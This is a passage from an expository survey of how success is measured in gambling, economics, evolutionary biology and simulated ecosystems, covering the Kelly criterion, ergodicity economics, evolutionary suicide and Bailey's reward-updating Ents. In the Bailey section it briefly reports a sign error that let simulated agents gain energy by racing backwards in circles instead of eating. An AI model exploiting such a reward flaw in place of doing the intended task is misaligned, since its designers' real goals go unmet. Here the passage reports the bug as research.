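Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts Samuelson's theoretical points but thinks the Kelly criterion is valuable in practice. He describes a simulation in which bettors start with 1,000 and make 700 bets in a row, each with an expected profit of 14%. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median Kelly bettor finished with 17,269, 166 finished with more than 100,000, and the unluckiest had 18 left. When bettors staked half the Kelly amount, the median fell to 8,043, but the worst result rose to 145 and the share who lost more than half their money fell from 8.4% to 1%. Ziemba recommends such smaller bets to anyone who needs protection against bad outcomes.

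The long run can also take more time than a person has. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the long run is "quite long" for risky ventures. In the coin game, someone who bets a quarter of her wealth has only a 69% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds and needs nearly 900 rounds for a 95% chance.

In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025) show that Samuelson's position has a surprising

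 consequence over long horizons (the co-author, Larry Samuelson, is a different economist). For common attitudes to risk, someone who maximises expected utility in effect plans for one particular mix of good and bad periods, and usually not the typical one. The mix is unusually favourable if she is only slightly averse to risk, and unusually bad if she is strongly averse. The gambler who maximises her mean wealth is in effect planning for a coin that lands heads 71% of the time. Eden and colleagues do not judge whether people ought to attend to such rare events. They mention that their model also describes populations, with extinction in place of financial ruin.

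The mean and the growth rate are useful to an evaluator for different purposes. A fund that backs a thousand independent gamblers can judge them by their mean, because it collects all the winnings. Someone choosing one gambler to manage her pension has good reason to look also at the median and the worst results.

### The dispute over ergodicity economics

Ole Peters and his collaborators think the difference between the two averages exposes a mistake in economics as a whole. They call their alternative *ergodicity economics*. The coin game is its best-known example and perhaps its most striking, according to the London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics*. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argue that a person should look at what happens to her wealth over time, averaging its logarithm if each round multiplies it and the wealth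 itself if each round adds or subtracts a fixed sum. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), by Peters and Alexander Adamou, generalises this into a method for turning a rule of growth into a utility function. The caution that economists treat as a personal taste would then largely follow from a person's circumstances.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility theory only describes choices between probability distributions and assumes nothing about time. They also construct a case in which the growth rate is a bad guide to choice. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Under process A, each round divides her wealth by 1,000, which leaves her with a fraction of a cent. Under process B, each round has a one in 10,000 chance of dividing her wealth by 10^200,000, and otherwise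 multiplies it by 10. This gives her a chance of over 99.9% of ending with $10 million. Virtually everyone would choose B, but A has the higher average growth rate because the logarithm gives enormous weight to the rare disaster in B.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares ergodicity economics with expected utility theory on a standard investment problem. Ergodicity economics maximises growth, which gives the share to invest in stocks as (μ − r)/σ², where μ is the expected return on stocks, r the safe rate of interest and σ the volatility of stocks. Expected utility theory gives (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. If stocks are expected to earn 4 percentage points more than the safe rate and have a volatility of 20%, the first formula gives a share of 100%. The second gives 100% if γ is 1 and 50% if γ is 2. Toda objects that ergodicity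 economics makes few testable predictions and does not cover investors who must also decide how much to spend in each period of their lives.

In the experiment reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, people's choices between gambles were close to linear utility when gains were added and to logarithmic utility when they were multiplied, as Peters's theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues object that the experimenters paid for only ten randomly selected rounds out of 312, so participants had little idea how a choice would affect their final payment, and that the multiplicative version was harder to assess. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), Matthew Ford and John Kay describe the whole programme as traditional growth optimisation with a "new metaphysical justification". Peters and ten others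 responded in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making”* (2023) that this description rests on a misunderstanding and that the two theories make different predictions. Ford and Kay maintain in their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that their criticism remains unanswered.

Both sides of this dispute agree on the numbers in the coin game. The critics are right that these numbers cannot determine what a person should want. But Peters's warning is still useful, because an evaluator who reports only the mean of many runs may describe an outcome that hardly any agent will experience.

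### What fitness measures

If biologists measured fitness by counting an animal's actual offspring, it would depend partly on luck, even though fitness might seem to be a success function that nature supplies. Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979), in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, discuss identical twins, one of whom is killed by lightning before having children. The survivor was not fitter, because both had the same tendency to survive and reproduce. On this *propensity* view, fitness is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped.

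It is hard to specify how many offspring make a type fit, and over what period. In *Rethinking the Propensity Interpretation* (1989), Beatty and Susan Finsen pointed out that a type can do well over a short period and badly over a long one. In Cohen's seed example, the lineage that germinates every seed has the highest expected number of offspring next year but is certain to disappear eventually. John Thoday had suggested in *Components of Fitness* (1953) that fitness is the probability of leaving descendants after a very long time, such as a hundred million years. Biologists cannot measure that probability in a living organism, so a short-term measure is usually the only practical choice.

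Models also differ in what they must include. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, a single growth rate can account for differences between places because it includes migration and the ways organisms alter their surroundings, but differences between years require extending the model. *On geometric mean fitness* argues that the geometric mean is not limited to organisms with separate yearly generations, since long-run growth rate plays the same role in continuous time, but accepts that there are real reasons to question the criterion.

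The geometric mean describes a lineage's growth rather than its chance of survival, and *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* stresses that survival also depends on how much growth varies. Suppose two lineages start with 20 animals each. One multiplies by 1.02 every year. The other multiplies by 3.06 or 0.34 with equal probability, so its geometric mean is also 1.02. Three bad years in a row would leave the second lineage with less than one animal, so it has at least a one-in-eight chance of dying out within three years, while the first is still growing.

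### When markets select the better trader

Some economists have argued that market competition sorts agents as an evaluator would. Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer can predict which road will still have travellers on it, although none of them planned well. Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, defended the assumption that firms maximise profit with a similar argument, that firms which behave otherwise tend to go out of business. The related *market selection hypothesis* is that markets shift wealth towards traders with more accurate beliefs.

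In a simple betting market, for example, each trader divides all her money between heads and tails, and the traders share the pot in proportion to how much they bet on the side that came up. The coin lands heads 60% of the time. Anna knows this and puts 60% of her money on heads, while Ben thinks the coin is fair and puts 50% on each side. Heads multiplies Anna's wealth relative to Ben's by 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.8. Her relative wealth grows by about 2% a round in the long run, so she eventually owns almost all the money.

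Suppose Anna knows the odds but likes risk, and puts 75% on heads. The factors become 1.5 and 0.5, her relative wealth shrinks by over 3% a round, and Ben takes over the market even though his belief is false. Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved general results of this kind in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). When traders save at the same rate, wealth moves to those whose bets are closest to the ones Kelly would choose, and a well-informed trader with a different attitude to risk may disappear.

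Their later paper, *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), models traders who decide how much to spend and save. If they can trade claims on every possible event, total wealth stays within bounds and everyone is equally patient, then traders with accurate beliefs win, whatever their attitudes to risk. If patience varies, a patient trader with slightly wrong beliefs can beat a more accurate but less patient one by saving more. And if there are events that traders cannot insure against, the hypothesis can fail. Real markets have many such events, so a trader's survival is weaker evidence of good judgement than Friedman's argument implies. Even where selection works perfectly, it identifies the traders who accumulate wealth, so an evaluator learns little from it about whether the market serves anyone else.

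### Evolutionary suicide

Selection can also cause a population to adapt in a way that makes it unable to persist, which biologists call *evolutionary suicide*. A harvesting model shows how this can happen even though every newcomer passes the invasion test.

Suppose that harvesters live on a stock of fish. Each harvester catches a fixed share of the stock a year, needs one tonne to survive and replace itself, and has more young if it catches more. With S tonnes of fish, the stock's yearly growth rate before harvesting is

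(S − 20)(100 − S)/4000

so it peaks at 40% when there are 60 tonnes. Below 20 tonnes the fish are too scattered to breed successfully, and the stock declines even if nobody catches any. Suppose also that the number of harvesters changes slowly compared with the stock.

At first each harvester catches 1/80 of the stock. They break even when the stock is 80 tonnes, where it regrows by 24 tonnes a year and feeds 24 harvesters. Then a more aggressive type appears, which catches 1/70 of the stock. At 80 tonnes, each harvester of this type gets 1.14 tonnes, so the type multiplies. The stock falls to 70 tonnes, where harvesters of the old type get only 0.88 tonnes each and die out. There are now 26 harvesters, so someone who judged the population by its size would call the change an improvement.

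The next type of harvester catches 1/50 of the stock a year. At 70 tonnes, each one gets 1.4 tonnes, and the type replaces the residents as easily as they replaced the type before. It is still multiplying at 60 tonnes, because each harvester still catches 1.2 tonnes. Once there are more than 20 of them, they take more than 40% of the stock a year, which the fish cannot replace at any stock size. The harvesters begin to go hungry when the stock falls below 50 tonnes, but their numbers fall too slowly to save the fish. The stock drops below 20 tonnes and disappears, and then the harvesters starve.

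The result depends on the threshold. If fish bred well at any density, more aggressive types would leave a smaller stock and eventually fewer harvesters, but there would be no sudden collapse. Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen show more generally in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Evolutionary Suicide* (2001) that evolution by small steps can destroy a viable population only if the change from viability to extinction is abrupt. The model also leaves out things that might prevent the disaster, such as separate ponds whose cautious residents could recolonise an empty one, or harvesters who punish greed. The model shows that the disaster is possible, and biologists have also observed it in laboratory bacteria. An evaluator would need to measure the fish as well to avoid being misled by the rise from 24 to 26 harvesters.

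### Why the best reward may differ from fitness

Even an evaluator who accepts fitness as the measure of success has to decide what reward the agent should learn from. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009) study this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They take a fitness function F as given, let an agent learn from some reward function R during its lifetime, and score the resulting history h by F. The *optimal reward* is the one that gives the highest expected fitness:

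R* = argmax over R of E[F(h)]

F corresponds to the evaluator's success function G, and nothing in the definition requires R* to resemble it.

In one of their experiments, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness is the number of time steps when it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, but drinking by itself adds nothing to fitness. The researchers searched through many possible rewards and found that the best ones also rewarded the agent for not being thirsty. Agents that learned from these rewards achieved higher fitness than agents that learned from fitness alone. In another experiment, food appeared only in the second half of the agents' lives, and a reward for opening boxes led them to practise a skill they later used to get food.

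Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute such gains to the agent's limitations. An agent that knew its world fully and could plan perfectly would work out that it must drink in order to eat, so an extra reward for drinking would not help it. A limited agent may not discover this in time. The best reward therefore depends on how the agent learns, how long it lives and where it lives. In a world where the same agent could eat while thirsty, the reward for drinking might waste its time. As Bailey also argued, an agent's reward may not reveal the goal behind it. For example, rewarding an agent for drinking can be the best way to keep it well fed.

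### Persistence of what, and for how long

In *An Optimal Strategy of Evolution* (1974), the biologist Lawrence Slobodkin and the mathematician Anatol Rapoport compare evolution to a game in which the players can never leave the table and spend their winnings. The only prize is to stay in the game. A lineage therefore lacks a poker player's reason to risk ruin for a fortune, which is that she can enjoy it afterwards. It does well to keep its stakes small and remain able to respond to whatever comes next.

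Persistence is easy to observe and takes account of dangers that nobody thought to list. It would also count against the last harvesters, despite their impressive individual success. But it rewards caution without limit. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* compares the Kelly criterion with a measure that divides average growth by its variability. For a bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning, the Kelly bettor stakes 20% of her wealth, while the best choice by the other measure is not to bet at all. A gambler who never bets avoids losing, and a spore that lies dormant for centuries avoids most of the risks of life. If persistence were the only criterion, both would count as great successes, and an inert object such as a stone would rank even higher.

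The choice of horizon causes more practical trouble. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, a robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk on each trip that somebody in a crowd destroys the robot, and the safe route takes 20 steps. With the risk included, the direct route earns an average of about 89 points on a single trip and the safe route earns 80. Because a destroyed robot earns nothing more, the direct route has the higher expected total only for up to 22 trips, after which the safe route does. Here, unlike in the coin game, comparing means favors the right route if the evaluator uses a long enough horizon.

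A trial may not reveal the problem, however. An evaluator who sends one robot along each route for 50 trips has a 60% chance of seeing both survive. If they do, the robot on the direct route will have 4,500 points and the other will have 4,000, and the record will contain no sign of danger. To learn how risky the route is, the evaluator needs many robots, a long trial or some knowledge of the crowd. An evaluator studying a forum or a fishery may have only one to observe, and its collapse would end the trial.

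It is also uncertain what has to persist. Ford Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen (2018), in *Processes and Patterns of Interaction as Units of Selection*, argue that selection can act on a process that different organisms carry out at different times, an idea they summarize as "it's the song, not the singer." Many kinds of bacteria convert nitrogen from one form to another, and the nitrogen cycle continues as the species involved come and go. A market can also outlive all of its original firms. If the evaluator cares about the process, the loss of a participant may not be a failure and might even help by making room for a better one, though an investor in one of those firms would still count its closure as a failure.

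Persistence also does not distinguish useful survivors from harmful ones. The fungus that causes chestnut blight has persisted in North America for more than a century and killed billions of chestnut trees. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether the evaluator measures the persistence of the fungus or of the chestnut forest. An evaluator could instead treat persistence as a minimum requirement, for example by seeking the largest catch that keeps the yearly risk of collapse below 1%. This excludes both the last type of harvester and the one who never fishes. But the 1% is again a choice, and the rule has the same form as the taxi owner's energy limit, which no single reward could reproduce.

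## Simulated ecosystems in which agents learn and evolve

The harvesters in the fishing model ruin themselves because each new type catches more than the last. In Bailey's simulated ecosystem, the experimenter's reward function leads the population into a similar trap. The creatures earn rewards for food, for offspring and for collecting useless coins, and Bailey then adds more and more coins to their world.

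### A reward function that pays for useless coins

The creatures, called Ents, live on a patch of ground where plants turn light into food. Each run starts with 100 of them. An Ent lives for at most 200 seconds of simulated time and starves if it doesn't eat. Once it is large enough and has stored enough energy, it can become ready to breed, and then gives birth when another Ent touches it. Fifty times a second, each Ent chooses actions such as turning, moving, biting or picking something up. A single neural network controls all the Ents and learns from all their experience.

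The reward at each step is

R = θ_food·f + θ_young·b + θ_pain·p + θ₁ΔC₁ + θ₂ΔC₂ + θ₃ΔC₃ + θ₄ΔC₄

where f is the mass of food eaten, b is the number of offspring and p stands for pain, which includes injury and early death. C₁ to C₄ are four things that Ents can hold and give to each other, and ΔC is the change in an Ent's holding. C₄ is coins. Each θ is a weight. An offspring is worth 1 point at first, a coin 0.3 and a unit of food 0.3, while early death costs 1 point. Four coins therefore pay more than one offspring, although coins provide no energy and take time to collect.

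Bailey chose the starting weights by trial and error, looking for a population that could sustain itself and would also collect coins. This first stage of training used resets, starting a new population whenever all the Ents died. The coin trials were *non-episodic*, meaning each ran continuously and ended if the population died out.

In a preliminary test with fixed behaviour and a constant supply, populations coped with 30 coins per ten seconds but always collapsed at 50 or more. In the main experiment, the supply started at ten coins per ten seconds and rose steadily, reaching 107 after 10,000 seconds in the slow version and 150 in the fast one. It then kept rising until the population died out or the run reached 20,000 seconds.

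### How RULE adjusts the weights

Bailey's method for changing the weights is called RULE, for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation. It works as follows.

1. At birth, an Ent inherits from its mother a weight θᵢ for each kind of reward and a table of expectations Eᵢ(τ). The table gives the total reward of kind i that an Ent should have collected by age τ, in age bands of 20 seconds.
2. During the Ent's life, the program adds up the rewards of each kind that it actually receives, Aᵢ.
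3. When the Ent becomes a mother, the program compares Aᵢ with Eᵢ(τ) for her current age.
4. If she has collected more than expected, the program raises the weight by a fixed amount βᵢ and the expectation by a fixed amount αᵢ. If she has collected less, it lowers them by the same amounts.
5. The child inherits the new weights and expectations.

The weight for pain never changes, which gives the other weights a fixed point of comparison.

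If a mother should have earned 6 points from coins by her age but has earned only 4, her child's coin weight will be about 0.289 instead of 0.3. The size of the shortfall doesn't matter, so the child's weight would be the same if she had earned 5.9 points. A line of mothers needs about 24 more downward steps than upward ones to bring the weight down to 0.03.

This procedure can lower the coin weight even while coins are becoming more plentiful and many Ents collect more than expected. According to Bailey, Ents who spend their time on coins have fewer young, so they pass on fewer increases than the others pass on decreases. He compares the process to a majority vote, which is apt because the Ents share one network that does not observe their individual weights. A child with a low coin weight behaves no differently from its neighbours, but its rewards help to train the network that controls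 them all. Only mothers vote, once for each child, so RULE tends to favour whatever helps Ents to reproduce.

### Results of the coin trials

Bailey ran versions of the experiment that differed in what could change. "Bodies" in the table refers to evolution, in which children inherit a random mixture of their parents' genes for traits such as size and lifespan, with small mutations. The table shows how many populations survived and, where none did, the average time of collapse.

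| What could change | Fast rise in coins | Slow rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 (5,020 s) | 0 of 10 (6,192 s) |
| Bodies | 0 of 10 (3,920 s) | 0 of 10 (4,940 s) |
| Behaviour | 0 of 10 (7,925 s) | 0 of 10 (9,970 s) |
| Behaviour and bodies | 0 of 10 (5,940 s) | 0 of 10 (8,930 s) |
| Behaviour and reward weights (RULE) | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Behaviour, reward weights and bodies | 0 of 12 (7,340 s) | 9 of 12 |

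All 80 populations with fixed rewards collapsed, though learning delayed the collapse by more than half. With RULE and no evolution, 83% of populations survived the fast rise and 80% the slow one. Their average coin weight fell from 0.3 to 0.04 in the fast rise and 0.03 in the slow one, while the weights for food and offspring hardly changed. The Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer abandoned food or mates for them.

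The difference between RULE and fixed rewards is too large to be luck, but its cause is less certain. Bailey says that learning with fixed rewards cannot solve the problem because it always optimizes the same reward function. Yet he points out that Ents who collected fewer coins, lived longer and had more offspring would have earned more reward under the original weights, but the populations died out before they discovered this.

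The discount on future rewards may have made it harder for the network to learn to give up a coin now to avoid starvation a minute later. Each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 1%, and there were 50 steps in a second, so a reward ten seconds away counted for less than a hundredth of an immediate one. Bailey reports no trials with a learner that discounted future rewards less, which might have survived longer with the same weights. He also leaves a comparison between RULE and fixed rewards for seeking novelty to later work.

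Adding evolution to RULE had opposite effects depending on how quickly the coin supply rose. When it rose quickly, all 12 populations died. Bailey suggests that harmful combinations of genes outweighed helpful ones under stress, and that the populations collapsed before RULE could save them. When the supply rose slowly, nine of 12 populations survived, and the Ents changed a great deal. In one population he describes, their maximum mass fell from 25 to about 14 kilograms, their maximum lifespan fell from 200 to 118 seconds, and they began to breed at a much smaller size. This population grew dramatically after about 14,000 seconds, and eventually collected coins as fast as they fell without collapsing.

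### Vitamins and poisons

In another set of trials, the coins directly changed an Ent's energy and its chance of becoming ready to breed. "Vitamins" raised both, and "poisons" lowered both. The weaker poison took away half a unit of energy and halved the chance of becoming ready to breed. The stronger one took away two units and cut the chance by 90%. A newborn Ent starts with one unit, which keeps it alive for about ten seconds.

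All 12 populations that received vitamins survived, six with stronger vitamins and six with weaker ones. The weight for collecting vitamins reached its maximum of 1 after about 4,000 seconds with the stronger vitamins and 8,000 with the weaker ones. The Ents came to live mainly on vitamins and ate far fewer plants.

Nine of 12 populations survived the weaker poison under the slow rise, and their coin weight fell to about 0.01. None of the 12 populations exposed to the stronger poison under the fast rise survived. Bailey attributes the difference to speed and describes a race between the harm from poison and the adaptation of behaviour. But according to his table of results, strength and speed changed together. He reports no trial of the weaker poison under the fast rise or of the stronger poison under the slow one, so either factor could explain the collapse. A caption in the appendix contradicts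 the table by labelling the fast trial "weaker poison", which would leave speed as the only difference. Bailey's published version has the same discrepancy.

He also tested how Ents respond to an unfamiliar object. He trained a population in a world without coins, set its coin weight to 0.001 and then introduced either ordinary coins or vitamins. The Ents ignored the coins for all 20,000 seconds. With vitamins, the weight began to rise noticeably after about 2,000 seconds and reached its maximum at about 15,000. However, the reward equation already contained a term for the new object, and RULE can adjust only existing terms, as Bailey acknowledges.

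### Population survival as the success function

Bailey does not expect to find a unique success function for an open-ended system, but he decides in advance that RULE succeeds only if it lets populations survive a coin supply that would otherwise kill them. In terms of J(π) = E[G(T)], his G is 1 if the population is alive at the end of the run and 0 otherwise. RULE's estimated J under the fast rise is therefore 10/12, or 0.83.

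The Ents never receive G as a reward, so using it does not contradict his main objection, which is to a permanent objective that directs what they do. But he needed some G to say that RULE works, and a different G could have given a different answer. If he had stopped the runs after 5,000 seconds, all 20 populations that learned with fixed rewards and did not evolve would still have been alive. They would have received a perfect score, and he would have seen no need for RULE.

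Survival also cannot be used to rank the populations that survive. Under the slow rise, RULE without evolution produces Ents that can live for 200 seconds and leave many coins on the ground. RULE with evolution can produce a much larger population of small Ents with short lives. Which population ranks higher depends on whether the evaluator values population size or individual lifespan.

An early programming mistake suggests that Bailey himself wanted his world to resemble a real ecosystem in some respects, as well as wanting the Ents to survive. Because of a wrong sign, the Ents gained energy by moving backwards, and they soon learned to race backwards in tight circles instead of eating. Bailey treats this as an amusing error, although an endless supply of energy is very good for survival.

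In the trials with vitamins and poisons, his second criterion was that weights should rise for beneficial objects and fall for harmful ones. He could apply it because he had made the objects and knew their effects. To use this criterion on a forum, moderators would first have to find out which posts are beneficial and which are harmful.

### What the final weights reveal

Bailey argues that the goal behind the Ents' behaviour cannot be inferred from the updated rewards, and supports this with the thought experiment about eating and competition for space. His results support it more directly. Under the slow rise, the average coin weight ended at about 0.03 both with and without evolution, but the Ents left many coins uncollected in one case, while the growing population in the other took nearly all of them. Ents with the same average coin weight can therefore behave very differently if their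 bodies and numbers differ.

The food weight is also a misleading measure of how much the Ents needed energy. In the trials with weaker vitamins, they needed as much energy as before but were getting it from vitamins, and the food weight fell from 0.3 to 0.04.

A weight could rise because the network learned to act in ways that increase it. Bailey looked for this in runs with a constant supply of coins and found no systematic increase, though he thinks it might happen in a more complex world.

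The weights are still useful to someone who knows how the world works. A rising coin weight is a fairly good sign that coins have started to help mothers, but it does not show whether the coins provide energy, speed up reproduction or keep Ents away from some danger.

### Learning without resets, testing on set tasks

An older design avoids the problem of judging a whole run by testing the agents. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) studied which kinds of world make it easier to learn without resets. In one of their small grid worlds, an agent has one long life in which to learn to gather lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad, and it earns 100 points for each salad.

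In a world that changed only through the agent's own actions, an agent trained without resets often got stuck in a corner or in an area with no ingredients. It solved none of the 100 test tasks, compared with 12% for an agent trained with resets. When new ingredients also grew at random places in the training world, the agent without resets solved 70%. Random changes seem to partly replace resets, because they bring the agent into new situations even when it behaves badly. An agent trained with both resets and random changes solved 95%. But too much change made it difficult for agents to learn long sequences of actions.

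Co-Reyes and colleagues can make these comparisons because every agent takes the same test, in worlds that always have resets and never change by themselves. The score measures what an agent has learned by the time of the test, but not how it lived while learning. Similarly, if we caught a fox and tested how quickly she finds food in an enclosure, we would learn something about her skill but very little about how she is doing in the wood.

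Such a test also treats learning as a search for a final solution, a view that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan criticise. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) argue that even research on agents that never stop learning relies too much on this view.

### Natural runs and laboratory tests

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), Gautier Hamon, Eleni Nisioti and Clément Moulin-Frier evolve small neural networks in a large grid world with no resets. The agents live, die and reproduce according to their internal energy, which depends on what they eat. The researchers first observe this "natural" environment as a whole, then place agents from it in small "lab" environments, where they can test particular hypotheses without giving the whole run a task.

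If agents in the large world leave some plants uneaten, they may be holding back because other agents are near, or they may have failed to find the plants. To test this, a researcher can put one agent in a small world with the same plants, then add a few neighbours in a second trial and see whether it eats less. The researcher has to measure something, such as plants eaten per minute, but does not have to decide whether eating more is better.

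An agent may behave differently in a small test world than in a crowd. When a behavior's payoff depends on how common it is, tests of single agents also can't show whether a population of them would survive.

### Evolution without rewards at large scale

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) uses no rewards. Its formal model is a game in which a list of the living agents and their parents replaces the reward function. Agents need water, energy and biomass to survive and reproduce. A child receives a copy of its parent's neural network with small random changes, and the network does not learn during the child's life. The largest worlds have over a million cells, and the largest populations have more than 60,000 agents.

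In one experiment, agents on dry land die of thirst early on, while those in the water multiply and use up the resources there. Agents with a compass then evolve the ability to travel far inland for resources and return to the water, and they do this much better than agents without one. These journeys evolve less reliably in small worlds, and some other behaviours appear only when the world and the population are large enough. Agents that can see also evolve to forage and attack better than agents that can't, again more reliably at large scale.

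The absence of a behaviour in a small simulation is poor evidence that evolution cannot produce it. Bejjani and colleagues increase the starting population in proportion to the area of the map, so it is hard to tell whether differences between map sizes come from the space or the number of agents.

Researchers build simulated ecosystems to see which behaviours emerge rather than to produce the best agent, so they don't need an overall score. But they still have to choose which behaviours to look for, and they need a standard for judging whether one group gathers more effectively than another. A population that stayed in the water would not have failed under the world's rules if it persisted as long as one that left.

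### Evolving the objectives themselves

RULE adjusts the weights in an equation that a person wrote. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) let language models write new reward functions. Each member of the evolving population pairs a reward function, written as a short program, with a policy that has learned from it. In every generation, the system scores each policy under every reward function. A pair survives only if its policy beats random actions and no other policy scores higher under the pair's reward function.

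Suppose a simulated robot has one reward function for jumping and another for keeping its head high, and a policy is trained on each. If the jumping policy also scores higher on head height than the policy trained for it, the head-height reward function and its policy are discarded. One language model then analyzes the remaining pairs and suggests what to try next, and another writes the code.

One of the environments is a card table where an agent can draw, play, retrieve and discard cards, but there is no game to win. The first objectives included putting cards in ascending order, and later ones combined patterns with prime numbers and divisibility. In one run, a policy trained on an arithmetic puzzle did so well under other reward functions that it displaced several specialists. The variety of policies recovered after the language models proposed new objectives. In another environment,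 a policy controlling a simulated cheetah learned to run backwards.

Bolouri and colleagues measure diversity by how much the policies differ in their scores across the population's reward functions. The final figure averaged 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a version without the planning model. But each version's figure is based on the reward functions it produced, and the researchers accept that these do not form a common scale. A policy library could look diverse partly because its reward functions happen to separate the policies well.

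Ten card tasks, fixed before evolution began, provided an outside comparison. A controller was trained to switch between 15 of the evolved policies. After 10,000 practice games, it won about 62% of its comparisons with policies that had trained from scratch on a single task for 20,000 games. Without the planning model, the figure was 53%. These are averages over only three evolutionary runs, but they suggest that the evolved behaviours are useful beyond the objectives that produced them.

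The objectives in Habitats change, but its agents are always judged by the same survival rule and ten tasks. Unlike the Ents, they train in episodes with resets. Bolouri and colleagues say that their environments are too limited and their runs too short to justify a claim of unbounded open-ended evolution.

### What a simulated ecosystem can establish

A simulation lets researchers rerun a history with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a fishery or a stock market. Bailey can switch off reward updating, keep everything else the same and watch 20 populations die. He can also repeat a run under the same conditions. This matters because two of the 12 populations with RULE collapsed under the fast rise, and an observer who saw only one of those two might have concluded that RULE was useless.

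The coin trials also show that a population can abandon a harmful reward without outside instruction, with only small adjustments at each birth. This is evidence against any general claim that agents must keep the rewards they start with.

It is much harder to know which real system, if any, works this way. Bailey suggests money could stand for energy in a model of firms, and bankruptcy for death. For people who post on social media, audience size could stand for reproduction. He admits such analogies can be strained. Firms can copy a successful rival at any time, whereas an Ent inherits its weights only once, from its mother. The coins also fall at a rate that doesn't depend on what the Ents do, but a platform may supply more of whatever its users already collect.

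Even a model with the right mechanism can give the wrong prediction if its rates of change are wrong. Among populations with both RULE and evolution, raising the growth in the coin supply by less than half reduced the number that survived from nine of 12 to none. Applying this to a real market would require measuring how quickly its conditions change and its firms adapt.

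## Measures of novelty and complexity that need no task

Bailey judged his Ents by whether their population survived, which gave him no way to rank the survivors. Researchers in artificial life, who build computer systems with some properties of living things, often ask whether a system keeps producing something new rather than whether it succeeds. A *novelty measure* is a statistic that tracks the appearance of new things without reference to a task.

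Tierra, an early simulation in which short programs copied themselves in a computer's memory, did not keep producing innovations, and neither did other simulations of evolution. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, credits this disappointing result with starting research on open-ended evolution.

### Evolutionary activity and the shadow run

A count of new things is a poor measure, because random copying errors also produce new things. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard classified systems by their *evolutionary activity*, a statistic meant to separate the effects of selection from those of chance. *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) describes the method.

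1. The researcher chooses which *components* to follow, such as genes, whole genomes or species.
2. The program records how long each component lasts.
3. A *shadow run* repeats the simulation, but wherever selection would decide the outcome, the program picks at random.
4. The researcher subtracts the shadow run's results from those of the main run. What remains is the time that components last beyond what chance would give them.

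Suppose there are two worlds of self-copying programs. In the first, a program's code has no effect on how often it copies itself, so all change is noise. In the second, some versions copy themselves faster than others. Each world runs for 1,000 generations, and copying errors create ten new versions per generation. Both worlds therefore produce 10,000 new versions, and counting them does not distinguish noise from evolution. The researcher then counts only the versions that last more than 500 generations, both in these worlds and in the shadow runs.

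| | New versions | Lasting over 500 generations | The same in the shadow run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World without selection | 10,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| World with selection | 10,000 | 45 | 5 | 40 |

The world of noise now scores zero. In practice its score would vary a little around zero, so the researcher would need several runs.

Bedau and colleagues originally sorted systems into three classes: those with no evolutionary activity, those with bounded activity, and those whose activity grows without limit. In 1997 they and Titus Brown had compared two artificial systems with the fossil record, and found that cumulative activity kept growing only in the fossil record. They had no shadow run for the fossils, since nobody can rerun life on Earth without selection. Instead, as Dolson and colleagues explain, they assumed that any species successful enough to leave fossils had probably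 done well for a long time. An evaluator of a real market would also need a substitute, since nobody can replay the market with customers choosing at random.

A component that never changes can also raise the activity score. If one of ten components survives for 1,000 generations while the other nine are repeatedly replaced, it adds about 100 generations to the average. The artificial-life researcher Alastair Channon therefore proposed using the median. The median solves this example, but it also keeps rising if more than half of the components persist unchanged.

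### Persistence filtering and the four MODES measures

Shadow runs are hard to build because the programmer has to find every point where selection acts. Dolson and colleagues propose a simpler *persistence filter*. The program labels each organism at some moment, and offspring inherit the label. After t generations, the researcher counts only the labeled organisms that still have living descendants. Bailey used persistence as his criterion of success, but Dolson and colleagues use it only to remove noise.

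The right t depends on what the researcher wants to remove. Harmful mutations usually disappear within a few generations, but neutral ones can last much longer. Without selection, a population of 1,000 asexual organisms typically takes about 2,000 generations before all its living members descend from a single original member. Selection shortens this time, and Dolson and colleagues mostly set t equal to the population size. The filter still lets through some lineages that survived by chance, and it delays every result by t generations.

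They then compute four measures from the components that pass the filter:

- *Change* is the number of components that were not present at the previous check.
- *Novelty* is the number that were not present at any earlier check.
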